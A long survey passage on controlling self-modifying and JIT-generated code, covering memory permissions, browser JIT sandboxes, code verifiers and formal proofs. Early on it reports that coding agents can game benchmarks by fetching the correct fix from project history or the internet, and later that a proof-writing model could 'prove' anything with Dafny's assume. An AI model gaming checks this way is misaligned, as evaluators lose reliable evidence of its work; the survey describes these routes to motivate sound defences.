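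Deleting code can be enough to pass a weak test. Suppose a program crashes when it opens a certain image, and the test checks only that the program finishes without an error. Deleting the code that opens images would pass the test. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. Their finding is mainly evidence against the acceptance check. GenProg may often have searched the right part of the program, but a faulty check could accept a deletion as a repair.

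Program repair now relies mainly on language-model agents, which can write new code in any file of a project. Researchers often test them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and the strongest agents solve most of these problems. This wider freedom has created new ways to cheat. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that a project's stored history may contain the correct repair, which an agent can find with one command. An agent with internet access can also download it.

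*Arctic-SWE* therefore cuts agents off from both the later history and the network, during training and testing. Limiting which files agents may change would not have closed either route, because neither requires changing a forbidden file. With the isolation in place, a few problems could no longer be graded, even with the correct repair. After removing these and a few others with unrelated defects, the researchers had 483 problems left.

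### Growing by small changes

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes limiting the size of each change. The system would be built from a very large number of small pieces of knowledge, which it adds or removes based on experience. Each change should then have only a small effect, and the system can keep testing the new piece as it gains more experience. Much of the earlier research was instead about whether a system could prove that a proposed change to itself was safe and beneficial.

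The drawback is that people have to educate the system by choosing what it experiences and testing what it has understood, which could take far longer than installing a finished program. Small risks also add up. If each addition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault after 1,000 additions is about 63%. A system that quickly removes unhelpful pieces may lose some that would have become useful later, as Christen's program does when it discards unfinished code.

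*The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (Skaba, 2018) describes a robot control system that grows in a similar way. It generates tiny programs, connects them into a network, and adds or removes programs and connections as it runs. Skaba argues that no system can program itself from nothing, so the part that changes sits on top of a hand-written core. The core limits each running program's computing time, which stops endless loops. But the programs depend on one another, and Skaba observed that removing a single program or connection occasionally triggered many more removals.

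## Controlling when written memory can run as code

A program that edits source code can be limited to certain files or functions. But a JIT compiler writes machine code directly into memory, so controlling it means controlling which memory the processor may execute. Operating systems do this by setting permissions on blocks of memory called pages.

### Pages and permissions

A page on a PC is usually 4,096 bytes long. For each page, the operating system records whether the program may read it, write to it or execute it. If an instruction attempts an access that these permissions don't allow, the processor blocks it and the operating system normally ends the program. A program can ask to change the permissions of its own pages by calling `mprotect` on Linux and macOS or `VirtualProtect` on Windows.

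These permissions limit the damage from memory-corruption bugs, programming errors that let a program write outside the space meant for its data. An attacker who exploits such a bug can often put bytes of their choice into memory, and those bytes can run as code if the processor is allowed to execute that memory. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, adopted W^X in 2003 to prevent this. According to the encyclopedia article *W^X*, the rule is fairly simple to apply on processors that support separate permissions for each page.

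All modern operating systems keep ordinary code in memory that programs cannot write to, but JIT compilers were long an exception. De Mooij writes in *W^X JIT-code enabled in Firefox* that almost all of them used pages that were readable, writable and executable at once, because the compilers often need to change code they have already written.

### W^X and a ban on new code

W^X only forbids a page from being writable and executable at the same time, so a program may still write code to a page, give up write permission and then execute the code. A stricter rule forbids a page from ever becoming executable once the program has written to it. A JIT compiler can work under W^X by changing a page's permissions before running the code it wrote there, but under the stricter rule it can't run that code at all.

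Some systems impose the ban on ordinary applications. The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, give iOS, smart TVs and game consoles as examples. macOS has an optional sandbox rule against generating code, which Gaynor discusses in *The mysterious case of (deny dynamic-code-generation)*. On NetBSD, a program must supply a special argument to be able to make a writable page executable later, as Engelke (2023) notes in *Code Generation for Data Processing*.

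Even the ban covers only machine code, so an interpreter can still run new text. The processor executes the interpreter's own fixed instructions and treats the text as data. In the earlier shop example, `run("delete_orders()")` would delete the orders without breaking either rule. Page permissions therefore can't replace a limit on what interpreted text may do.

### From writing to running

Suppose a JIT compiler generates a function that returns 42. On x86 processors, the Intel and AMD chips in most PCs, the function can consist of six bytes: `b8 2a 00 00 00 c3`. The byte `b8` means "put the next four bytes in the result register", `2a 00 00 00` is the number 42, and `c3` means "return". Under W^X, the compiler takes these steps:

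1. It asks the operating system for a page that it can read and write but not execute.
2. It writes the six bytes to the page.
3. It asks the operating system to remove permission to write and add permission to execute.
4. On some processors, it clears old instructions from the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor.
5. It jumps to the first byte, and the function returns 42.

The code is vulnerable between steps 2 and 3. Most large programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory, and `mprotect` changes a page's permissions for all of them. An attacker who can trigger writes from a second thread could change `2a` to `64` before step 3. The compiler would then make the page executable, and the function would return 100 when called. This would not violate W^X, because the page would never be writable and executable at once.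 A real attacker would replace instructions rather than a number.

Changing an existing function makes its whole memory page writable again. The compiler needs to alter only one byte to make the function return 43, but every other function on the page is also writable until the compiler finishes.

### Why browsers stopped switching

Firefox 46, released in 2016, applied W^X to all code from its JIT compilers. De Mooij measured a slowdown of less than 1% on Kraken and Octane, two JavaScript benchmarks. On SunSpider, an older benchmark, the slowdown was less than 3% on Windows and Linux and less than 4% on macOS, where `mprotect` is slower. Most SunSpider tests finish in a few milliseconds, so any delay in compiling noticeably affects the results.

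Lehmann (2021), in *Write-protection of generated code with PKEYs/PKU*, reported a much larger slowdown for V8, where switching permissions made compiling WebAssembly, a compact code format for demanding web programs, 3 to 10 times slower. This figure covers only compilation, whereas de Mooij timed whole benchmarks, which include running the code. The slowdown also depends on the number of switches. For asm.js, a forerunner of WebAssembly, Firefox compiled a whole module and then switched its permissions once.

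In 2023 Mozilla turned W^X off for JIT code in the Firefox processes that run web pages. De Mooij, posting as jandem, wrote in *Consider disabling code memory protection in the content process* that W^X added a fair amount of overhead to page loading and to Speedometer 3, a benchmark that simulates the use of web applications. When Mozilla briefly withdrew the change because of crashes, a loading-time score for one Reddit page rose from 310 to 329. It fell back to 312 when Mozilla restored the change. The largest improvements on individual pages were 6% to 7%.

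Mozilla (2023) also judged that W^X did little to stop attackers because ways around it had become widely available. nbp's *Make JIT Spraying implausible* outlines one in which an attacker puts chosen numbers in an ordinary script, and the compiler copies them into executable memory as part of its normal work. W^X can't prevent this because the compiler is allowed to write there.

Other browsers made similar choices. De Mooij noted that V8 had recently stopped switching memory between writable and executable. Degazio (2024), in *Add optional mprotect mode for executable memory on Intel*, wrote that Safari's engine did not use the operating system's page protection for generated code on Intel processors, and expected a simple version of that protection to reduce performance by 10% to 30%. Apple's own processors are an exception, because they do not allow memory to be writable and executable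 at once.

Switching a page's permissions can also fail. A Mozilla bug report describes Firefox crashing after the operating system refused to make a page writable, probably because the program's memory had become too fragmented.

### Permissions for one thread

Newer processors can give one thread permission to write without giving it to the others. On Intel and AMD chips, this feature is called memory protection keys. The program labels its code pages with a key once. Each thread has its own setting for that key in a processor register, and a thread that needs to write changes only its own setting. According to Lehmann's team, this change takes about 20 processor cycles, or less than ten billionths of a second at 3 GHz.

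These keys can remove permission to write but not permission to execute. The result is weaker than W^X because other threads can still run a function while a compiler thread changes it, but stronger in that they can't write to the page. Apple's processors switch each thread between writing and executing, which gives true W^X per thread.

Hardware support was limited when V8 began to adopt keys. In comments on V8 CFI Plans, engineers estimated that about 20% of Chrome installations on Linux and about 1% on ChromeOS supported keys, while Windows and macOS did not support them. According to Debian's copy of *thread_isolation.cc*, a file from Chrome, keys were broken in Linux kernels before version 5.13. On computers with neither keys nor Apple's equivalent, the function V8 uses to unlock code memory does nothing.

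Apple's *Protecting code compiled just in time* sets out further precautions for browser developers. An application must first declare that it uses a JIT compiler. The developer must build the instructions that unlock memory directly into the compiler's code, because an attacker could misuse a separate unlocking function to write anywhere. While the memory is unlocked, the compiler must not rely on variables on the stack, since another thread might change them. On devices that support it, Apple adds a cryptographic signature to the address of the generated code and stops the process if the signature is wrong.

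### How V8 plans to check generated code

In *Control-flow Integrity in V8*, V8's developers assume that an attacker can already read and change any ordinary memory in the process, at any time, from another thread. The aim is to stop that attacker from running their own machine code.

Part of the design protects jumps in existing code. Programs often store the address of the next function in memory, where an attacker could replace it. Processors with "landing pads" let such a jump land only on a specially marked instruction. An attacker could still choose among many of these, so V8's developers also want to check that the function accepts the right types of value. Some ARM processors can sign addresses instead. The processor can protect the addresses that functions return to by signing them or keeping them in a shadow stack, a separate list that ordinary instructions can't change.

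Protection keys stop the attacker from writing to executable pages, but V8 first assembles each function's generated code in an ordinary buffer, which the attacker can change before V8 copies it to an executable page. V8's developers could protect the buffer as well, but the attacker could then change V8's pointer to the buffer, and so on. The developers chose instead to treat the buffer as untrusted and check its contents before V8 copies them.

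The plans call for a verifier that applies these checks:

- The code may use only permitted instructions. It may not make system calls (requests to the operating system) or change its thread's protection keys.
- A jump to a fixed address must go to the start of an instruction in the same function, a valid entry point in another generated function, or a built-in function.
- A jump to an address that the program looks up must follow the landing-pad rules.
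- The bytes of a landing pad may not appear by accident, for example inside a number.

The rule about the start of an instruction matters because x86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. In `b8 2a 00 00 00 c3`, a jump to the second byte would make the processor read `2a 00` as a subtraction and the next `00 00` as an instruction that writes to memory.

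The verifier runs in the same process as the attacker, so it needs a protected stack for its own variables. It copies the new function into protected memory before checking it, since otherwise the attacker could change the code after the check. It also keeps a protected record of where generated code is, so that a new function cannot overwrite part of an old one. After the check, V8 copies the function to an executable page and registers it as an allowed jump target.

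These checks don't establish that the function is correct. If an attacker changes 42 to 100 in the buffer, the code still passes every check. The verifier also doesn't stop generated code from corrupting memory, because the attacker can already corrupt it.

The plans list several ways around the verifier. V8's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, sometimes moves generated functions and needs the same protection while doing so. When a program pauses to handle a signal from the operating system, the system saves the processor's registers in memory, where another thread could alter them. An attacker might also change the address in a legitimate request to release memory. This could remove a protected page and let the program reuse that page's address without the protection. V8's developers want operating systems to let a program seal such pages permanently.

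Preliminary tests of the checks showed no slowdown on the JavaScript benchmark JetStream or on Speedometer. But comments in a source file from V8 (2022) list validating code writes as "not implemented", and in 2026 researchers still described V8's verifier as a future addition. One difficulty is that a verifier has to interpret machine code exactly as the processor does, even code that an attacker has designed to be misread. An engineer who had worked on the verifier for Native Client, an earlier Google sandbox, suggested checking a simpler form of the code and then translating it into machine code.

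### Separate compilers and engines without one

Another way to separate writing from execution is to give the same physical memory two addresses. One allows writing and the other allows execution, so the compiler can change code without switching permissions. De Mooij argues that the writable address should belong to a separate process, because an attacker who found it in the same process could use it to change the code. The two processes must then exchange messages, which takes time and makes the browser more complicated.

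Isolating the compiler also leaves the interpreter exposed. *NOJITSU* (Park, Dhondt and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine that needed no JIT compilation. The attack changed data that the interpreter relied on, causing it to call a function the script could not normally reach. The paper's defence, also called NoJITsu, uses protection keys to separate the engine's main kinds of data, including the interpreter's instructions, the compiler's working data and the objects that scripts create. Each part of the engine can then write only to the data it needs. The defence blocked the attacks tested and slowed the engine by 5% on average.

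Running JavaScript without a JIT compiler removes the need for writable code pages, but it slows programs much more. V8's developers added such a mode in 2019, and the Speedometer 2.0 benchmark ran about 40% slower in it. Half of the slowdown came from a slow interpreter for text patterns, which they expected to improve. Performance fell by 80% on a benchmark of programming tools, but by only 6% in a simulated session on YouTube's TV app. Removing the JIT compiler therefore affects an application that mostly plays video far less than one that computes heavily in JavaScript.

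Apple's Lockdown Mode and Microsoft Edge's Enhanced Security Mode disable JIT compilation to improve security. But *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling it would not have stopped 5 of the 12 exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025.

### Putting the whole engine in a sandbox

Sharma and colleagues built Mohabi, a version of Firefox that confines the entire JavaScript engine, including its interpreters and compilers, to a sandbox. The engine stays in the same process as the rest of the web page's code because the two interact too often for messages between processes to be practical. Extra instructions restrict the engine's writes to its own 256 GiB of address space. Before each write, these instructions keep only the lowest 38 bits of the address, which gives an offset below 256 GiB, and add the sandbox's starting address. A write to a corrupted address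 can therefore damage the engine's own data but not the browser's.

Mohabi uses similar instructions to control jumps. It divides code into 32-byte blocks, lets no instruction cross a block boundary, and rounds the target of each looked-up jump down to the start of a block. This prevents jumps into the middle of an instruction. A validator checks that generated code includes all these safeguards before the processor may execute it.

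At first, this checking was too slow. While a page was writable, another thread could change any part of it, so the validator had to recheck the whole page after every update. Sharma and colleagues solved this by giving each page a second, writable address outside the sandbox. To add code, a trusted function stops the engine from executing the page, writes through the outside address, checks only the new code and then allows execution again. Safe updates had doubled Mohabi's overhead, but with this method they added almost none.

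The validator also found mistakes in the researchers' own compiler changes. For example, the compilers filled unused space with zeros, which an x86 processor can read as instructions that write to memory without the safeguards. The researchers replaced the zeros with a byte that interrupts the program.

Mohabi scored 24% lower than ordinary Firefox on Speedometer 3.1 and 25% lower on JetStream. Turning off JIT compilation cut the Speedometer score by 53%. NoJITsu's 5% slowdown is much smaller, but it was measured on a different version of the engine with other benchmarks. NoJITsu also depends on Intel's protection keys, while Mohabi needs no special hardware beyond an x86 processor.

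The sandbox greatly reduces the amount of code that must be trusted to keep the browser safe. A fault anywhere in the roughly 784,000 lines of Firefox's JavaScript engine could expose the browser, whereas Mohabi relies on about 11,000 lines. The checks on data leaving the sandbox are incomplete, so an attacker who controls the engine could still send the browser misleading data. Completing those checks will add to the 11,000 lines. Sharma and colleagues examined several engine bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model had found in Firefox and concluded that Mohabi would confine the damage from all of them. They acknowledge that only long use in a real product would properly test its security.

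### Old instructions in the cache

Changed code can also fail without an attacker. Processors keep copies of recently used memory in caches, often separate ones for instructions and data. When a compiler changes a function, the new bytes go through the data cache, but the instruction cache may still hold the old ones. The processor can then run the old code.

Intel and AMD processors detect such changes automatically, but the detection is slow. Ordinary data stored close to code can also trigger it, so Engelke recommends keeping code and data on separate pages. On ARM, RISC-V and many other processors, the program has to clear the old instructions itself or ask the operating system to do it. In Mozilla's code for Firefox, the function that changes a page's permissions requires the programmer to state whether the old instructions need clearing.

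Clearing one processor core's cache may not be enough to ensure that changed code runs. Suppose a program on a RISC-V computer changes a function to return 43 instead of 42 and clears its current core's cache. If the operating system then moves the thread to another core that still holds the old instructions, the function returns 42. The fault may disappear when that core reloads its cache, and a developer who tests only on an x86 laptop would never see it. A debugger that reads the function from memory will show the new code even while the core runs the old instructions, and an acceptance check that examines memory can miss the fault for the same reason.

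## Checking or proving new code before it runs

Memory permissions determine whether the processor may run the code on a page, but they don't show that the code is safe, so many systems check new code before running it. Some scan it for forbidden patterns, some simulate every path through it, and some require a mathematical proof that it is safe.

### Why a safe check rejects some good code

A check is sound if everything it accepts is safe, and complete if it accepts everything that is safe. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects all code is sound and one that accepts all code is complete. For most questions about what programs do, no check can be both. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

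Take the property "never deletes a file", and suppose a perfect checker for it existed. An engineer who wanted to know whether some calculation P, which touches no files, ever finishes could give the checker this program:

```
run P
delete_file()
```

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will delete a file. A two-line program could first run another program, P, which deletes no files itself, and then delete a file. It would delete the file only if P finishes, so a perfect checker's answer would show whether P halts. No algorithm can determine that for every P.

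Strictly, the theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. In practice there are too many to check, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible contents.

The theorem does not apply to questions about the text of a program, such as whether it contains a certain instruction. Designers can therefore require code in a form whose text guarantees safe behaviour, and check for that form. The check rejects safe code in any other form, but that matters little if the compiler can be adapted to produce the required one.

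### Native Client's rules

Native Client, a Google sandbox that let websites run machine code in the Chrome browser, used this approach. It originally checked a whole program once, before starting it, and allowed no new code afterwards. Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code*, extended it to programs that generate and change code as they run. The main rules are:

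- Code may use only permitted instructions, arranged in 32-byte bundles, and no instruction may cross from one bundle into the next.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on the start of an instruction.
- A jump to an address that the program looks up must land on the start of a bundle. An extra instruction, called a guard, rounds the address before the jump.
- The program may write only to its own data area.
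- Executable memory may contain instructions but no data.

A guard and the instruction it protects count as one instruction, so no jump can land between them and skip the guard. Mohabi, the sandboxed version of Firefox, uses the same 32-byte layout to prevent jumps into the middle of instructions.

The rules also exclude harmless code. The six-byte function from the previous section, `b8 2a 00 00 00 c3`, only returns 42, but Native Client rejects it for containing `c3`, the ordinary return instruction. That instruction takes its destination from the stack, where another thread could change the address just after a check. Compilers must instead produce code that loads the address into a register, rounds it there and then jumps to it.

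### Creating, changing and deleting code

A JIT compiler inside the sandbox cannot write to executable memory. To create a function, it writes the code to an ordinary buffer and calls Native Client's trusted code to install it. The trusted code copies the function to private memory, as V8's planned verifier would, and checks it there. It then reserves unused space in executable memory and copies the function into it.

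Native Client fills unused executable memory with halt instructions, which end the whole program. While it copies a function, it keeps a halt instruction in the first byte of each bundle until the rest of the bundle is in place. Jumps from outside can land only on the start of a bundle, so a thread that arrives too early ends the program instead of running a half-copied function.

Native Client has stricter rules for changing code in place. The new code must occupy the same bytes as the old, with the same boundaries between instructions and every guard unchanged. Its fixed jumps must stay within the same block of installed code. A compiler may therefore change 42 to 43 in `b8 2a 00 00 00`, but it may not replace two short instructions with one long one unless it deletes the whole block first. The rules are needed because Native Client has already approved other jumps to these instructions,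 and a paused thread may resume at any of them. If the boundaries stay fixed, those approvals remain valid, and Native Client has to check only the changed bundles and their jump targets.

Even replacing one safe instruction with another can be dangerous while the change is in progress. Ansel and colleagues give the example of replacing a five-byte "push 3" with a five-byte "jump 0", one byte at a time. After the first byte is written, memory contains "jump 3", an unchecked instruction that could take another thread out of the sandbox. In their experiments, careless changes could produce corrupted instructions on every processor they tested.

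If all the changed bytes lie within one aligned 8-byte block, Native Client replaces them with a single write. Otherwise it takes these steps:

1. It replaces the first byte of the instruction with a halt instruction.
2. It makes every processor core discard any instructions it has already fetched.
3. It writes the remaining bytes.
4. It makes every core discard its fetched instructions again.
5. It writes the first byte of the new instruction.

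Another thread can run the old instruction, the new one or the halt instruction, but never a mixture. The procedure protects the browser, but the halt instruction ends the program inside the sandbox, so a compiler still has to keep its threads away from code that it is changing.

When a function is deleted, a thread may be paused inside it, and that thread could resume in the middle of an instruction in a new function. Native Client puts a halt instruction at the start of every deleted bundle so that no more threads can enter. Before reusing the space, it waits until each thread has called the trusted code, since a thread running trusted code cannot be inside the deleted function.

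A counter keeps track of these calls. If a deletion raises the counter to 8 and one thread last called when it was at 7, Native Client keeps the memory out of use until that thread calls again. The compiler does not have to wait, because its deletion request returns immediately with a code that means "try again later".

### What the sandbox costs

On V8's own benchmarks, the sandbox slowed V8 by 28% on 32-bit x86 processors and 51% on 64-bit ones. Mono, which runs C# programs, slowed by 2% and 21% respectively. The 32-bit processors have hardware that confines a program to one area of memory, but the 64-bit version of the sandbox has to use guards instead. The slowest group of tests, on 64-bit V8, took almost three times as long as normal, mainly because the researchers had taken a shortcut in adapting how V8 stores large numbers.

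Most of the slowdown came from the guards that the check requires in the code and from the padding that keeps instructions inside bundles. Checking changes to code accounted for only about 2% of the total slowdown on 32-bit V8 and 5% on 64-bit V8.

Allowing code to change was worth this overhead. V8 speeds up access to an object's properties by writing their locations directly into its machine code. With this feature turned off, V8 ran about 12 times slower, even without a sandbox. Ansel and colleagues adapted the compilers by changing only 0.6% to 2.6% of the lines in each engine. They later adapted V8's new optimising compiler too, and the new version ran faster with a sandbox than the old version had without one.

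### RockJIT's narrower choice of jumps

Native Client lets a jump whose target is looked up at run time go to the start of any bundle. An attacker who can change functions' return addresses may still be able to chain together fragments of legitimate code, a technique called return-oriented programming. *RockJIT* (Niu and Tan, 2014) reduced the number of places each jump can reach.

RockJIT sets different limits for the JIT compiler and for the code it generates. It analyses the compiler's source code in advance to find where each jump may go when its destination is looked up at run time. For example, a call through a pointer may reach only functions that accept and return the right types of value. In the generated code, all looked-up jumps share one list of permitted destinations, because V8 installs new code about 50 times a second and a detailed analysis would take too long. This looser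 limit is less risky there because generated code may not make system calls.

RockJIT's verifier keeps three sets of addresses for generated code: those where instructions start, the destinations of jumps with fixed targets, and the destinations of jumps whose targets are looked up at run time. After each installation of new code, every jump destination must also be in the set of instruction starts.

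V8 contains 34,279 jumps whose destinations are looked up at run time. By Niu and Tan's count, each could reach about 233,000 places under Native Client's rule and an average of about 60 under RockJIT. They acknowledge that the number of destinations does not directly measure security, since an attack might need only a few well-chosen ones.

RockJIT slowed V8 by 14.6% on average on the Octane 2 benchmarks, and verification alone slowed it by 1.7%. A benchmark that mostly runs generated numerical code barely slowed, while one that mostly loads and compiles code slowed by 36.4%. Niu and Tan report slowdowns of 9% for RockJIT and about 51% for Native Client on the tests where they compare the two, although the underlying versions of V8 differed.

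### The eBPF verifier and its own errors

Linux applies a more extensive check to eBPF programs, which users can add to the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program could crash the computer or expose its data. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier simulates the paths through it. At each step, it records whether each register is empty or holds a number or an address. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and any bits whose values are certain.

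Suppose a program reads a byte from a network packet into `i` and then reads item `i` of a 16-byte table. The byte could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the program first tests whether `i` is less than 16, the verifier narrows the range to 0 to 15 on the path where the test succeeds and accepts a read on that path. The verifier also rejects programs that use a register before setting it, pass the wrong kind of value to a kernel function, or contain a loop it cannot prove will end. If it has examined a million instructions without finishing, it rejects the program.

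The verifier is incomplete because it forgets how numbers are related. If `i` is between 0 and 15 and the program sets `j` to `15 - i`, then `i + j` is always 15. The verifier records only that both numbers are between 0 and 15, so it concludes that the sum could be as high as 30 and refuses to let the program read that item of the table. (A compiler might avoid this by simplifying the sum first.)

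The verifier has also been unsound in practice. One flaw, CVE-2021-3490, made it miscalculate the ranges of 32-bit numbers after operations such as AND and OR. An attacker could use a number above its recorded range to write outside a table and run code with the kernel's full privileges.

In 2023, Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues translated the range calculations in 16 kernel versions into logical formulas and checked them automatically. They found errors in older versions and proved the calculations sound in the newest one they examined, Linux 5.19. The proof did not cover the rest of the verifier. In 2024, Hao Sun and Zhendong Su tested whether the values that registers held when programs ran were among those the verifier had recorded as possible. Within a month they found 15 new errors, two of which could let an ordinary user gain higher privileges.

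Sun and Su also worked on reducing the number of safe programs that are rejected. In their 2025 design, when the verifier cannot establish that an operation is safe, it requests a proof from software outside the kernel, and the kernel only has to check that proof. The design accepted 403 of 512 real programs that the standard verifier had wrongly rejected.

### Proofs that treat code as data

Sun and Su's design works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Many proofs about programs use Hoare logic, whose statements have the form {P} code {Q}. This means that if P is true before the code runs, Q is true afterwards. Usually the code is fixed, and P and Q describe only data.

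Shao and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2007. In their logic, instructions are bytes in memory, so P and Q can describe them and a write can change them. Suppose the function that returns 42 starts at address 100, and the program writes `2b`, the number 43, to address 101 before calling it. A proof in this style looks like this:

```
{ bytes 100–105 are b8 2a 00 00 00 c3 }
write 2b to address 101
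{ bytes 100–105 are b8 2b 00 00 00 c3 }
call address 100
{ the result is 43 }
```

The first step follows from the rule for writes, under which only the byte at 101 changes. A technique called separation logic makes this manageable in a large program. If a piece of code affects only one part of memory, everything the engineer has proved about the other parts still holds and doesn't need to be proved again.

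The second step relies on a separate proof that the code now at address 100 returns 43. An older proof that the function returns 42 is still valid, but it applies only when address 101 holds `2a`, so the engineer can no longer use it for this call.

One proof can cover many versions of the function. For any byte *v*, if address 101 contains *v* and the other five bytes are unchanged, the call returns *v*. Proving this covers all 256 possible writes to address 101, but not a write to address 100, which would replace the instruction itself. Limiting changes to a narrow region, as the address-field rule did in the 1945 EDVAC design, makes it possible to reason about every change in advance.

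Shao and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that their logic was sound. They also certified a series of examples that run on ordinary x86 hardware. However, Touili and Ye point out that an engineer has to hand-write the invariants, which are conditions that remain true as the program runs. Myreen adds that the logic does not prove that a program finishes or account for old instructions in the cache.

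### Myreen's model of old instructions

Myreen's logic models a processor with a memory and an instruction cache. Ordinary reads and writes use the memory, but the processor takes an instruction from the cache if its address is there. Before each instruction, the cache may load any set of addresses from memory and drop any others. These updates include some that no real cache could make, such as loading the whole memory at once, but a proof that holds for all of them also holds for the real ones.

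After the write to address 101, memory contains `2b` but the cache may still contain `2a`. The six bytes therefore count as data, because they count as code only if the cache agrees with memory or has no entry for them. Myreen assumes that one kind of jump, to an address held in a register, empties the cache. The engineer has to include such a jump before the new bytes run, or the proof will fail.

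This is a cautious reading of Intel's guidance that programmers should include a jump after changing code. The model covers only single-threaded programs, so it does not deal with the half-changed instructions that concerned Native Client's designers.

Myreen used this logic to prove a JIT compiler correct. The compiler translates a language with only eight instructions, such as "push", "subtract" and "jump", into x86 machine code. One version translates the whole program before running it. The other translates each part when the program first reaches it, then overwrites the call to the compiler with a direct jump to the new code. The proof shows that if the original program finishes and there is enough memory, the machine code also finishes and gives the same result.

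The proof covers every program the compiler will translate, so the generated code needs no check when it runs. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers took 0.128 seconds, about the same as an equivalent program in C. The proof scripts included 4,488 new lines and 8,182 lines from earlier projects. The self-modifying version of the compiler needed 2,550 of the new lines, about twice as many as the simpler version.

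This approach suits a code generator that people can describe precisely. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, so each candidate a model writes needs its own check or proof.

Recent work aims to bring such proofs closer to real software. Buzzetti extended an existing tool for proofs about machine code to programs that change some of their own instructions, while keeping the trusted base small. So far Buzzetti has verified a toy program in detail and sketched a proof for a realistic hot patcher. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* describes another logic that supports self-modifying code. Its case studies, taken from Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum, show that the logic can handle large programs, but such libraries might not modify their own code.

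### Searching a model that changes its own rules

Touili and Ye's method needs no handwritten proof. It models a program as a kind of pushdown system, with a finite set of positions in the program and a stack that can grow without limit. An ordinary rule moves the model from one position to another and may change the top of the stack. A self-modifying rule replaces one rule with another.

The analysis can work backwards from a position that the program should never reach. In the earlier example, a write turns "push 0b" at address 2 into "jump to 0b". Suppose the code at 0b is harmful. The program can reach it from address 2 only while the jump rule is in force, so the algorithm looks for the write that puts that rule in force, then for whatever leads to that write, and so on. If the search gets back to the program's starting state, the program can reach the harmful code.

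The stack can have any height, so the number of states may be infinite. Touili and Ye represent these states with a finite diagram, and the algorithm adds connections to it until no more apply. Within the model, the search is sound and complete. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because a pushdown system is less powerful than a general program.

Searching a self-modifying system directly is much faster than first translating it into an ordinary pushdown system. For a randomly generated system with 5,050 ordinary rules and eight self-modifying ones, the direct backward search took 23 seconds, while translating and then searching took about 26 hours.

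In another test, Touili and Ye analysed self-modifying versions of 13 well-known pieces of malware. Their method found the harmful code in all 13, while a standard model that ignored self-modification found it in none. The standard model was bound to miss it, because the harmful code in these versions could be reached only after the program had changed itself. The test also included no harmless programs, so it does not show how often the method raises false alarms. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) extended the method to properties that involve the order of events. Touili and Ye applied the extended method to 892 pieces of self-modifying malware, and it detected several that antivirus programs such as Kaspersky and Symantec had missed.

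The weak point is the translation from real code, which depends on another tool to work out which values registers and memory may hold. A mistake in that tool's results can hide a path to harmful code. The translation also assumes that each write replaces one instruction with another that has the same number of operands (the values it acts on). The model does not cover writes that shift the boundaries of later instructions.

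### Comparing guarantees and costs

| Method | What it establishes | Human work | Trusted base, apart from the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Client | Code stays inside the sandbox | Adapt each compiler once | The checker and the code that installs, changes and deletes functions |
| RockJIT | Code stays inside the sandbox and follows a narrower set of jumps | Adapt each compiler once | The verifier, the code installer and the tool that works out permitted jumps |
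| eBPF verifier | A program ends and uses only permitted memory | Rewrite safe programs that it rejects | The verifier and the kernel's own JIT compiler |
| Shao and colleagues' logic | Any property the engineer can state and prove, if the program finishes | Write invariants and a proof for each program | Coq and the model of the processor |
| Myreen's compiler | Translated programs give the right result | Write one long proof for the compiler | The proof checker, the model of the processor and a small program that loads the compiler |
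| Pushdown systems | The model cannot reach a chosen position | Choose what to look for | The translation into the model and the search program |

The first two methods check the code that the JIT compiler produces, so its code generator can stay outside the trusted base. But these methods, like V8's planned checks on generated code, would accept a function that returns 100 when it should return 42. Ruling out that error requires a precise specification of what the function should do and usually a proof that the code meets it.

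Language models are making such proofs easier to write. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked general-purpose models to write code with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where proofs need more detail. On a separate set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved considerably since then. These results are for ordinary code. A proof about self-modifying machine code must also account for which instructions are in memory at each step.

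A model that writes proofs does not have to be trustworthy, because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, but the specification must be right. If the shop from the earlier example specifies only that a price must be at least 80, a model can correctly prove that charging 5,000 is acceptable. A model could also avoid proving a statement by assuming it. Dafny's `assume` command tells the checker to take a statement for granted, and a program that assumes something false can "prove" anything. An acceptance check based on proofs therefore has to reject new assumptions, and the specification has to stay outside the permitted region.

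Proving that a change is an improvement is harder than proving that it is safe. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, would require a proof of improvement before every change.

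## How to get valid code from automatic changes

Checks and proofs can only reject bad code, so a search makes little progress if almost every change it tries is bad. Random changes to ordinary source code are usually bad. Researchers have responded with languages in which any sequence of instructions will run, rules that allow only legal changes, and, more recently, language models that propose changes like those a programmer would make.

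### Four levels of validity

The shop's pricing rule can go wrong at four levels:

| Level | What it requires | Code that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | The text follows the grammar of the language | `price * ;` |
| It has correct types | Every name exists, and every operation gets the kind of value it needs | `price * true` |
| It runs | The program finishes without crashing | `price / 0` |
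| It is useful | The result helps with the task | `price * 0` |

Compiling code checks its grammar and types, but you usually have to run it to find out whether it crashes, and only a test or an evaluator can show whether it is useful.

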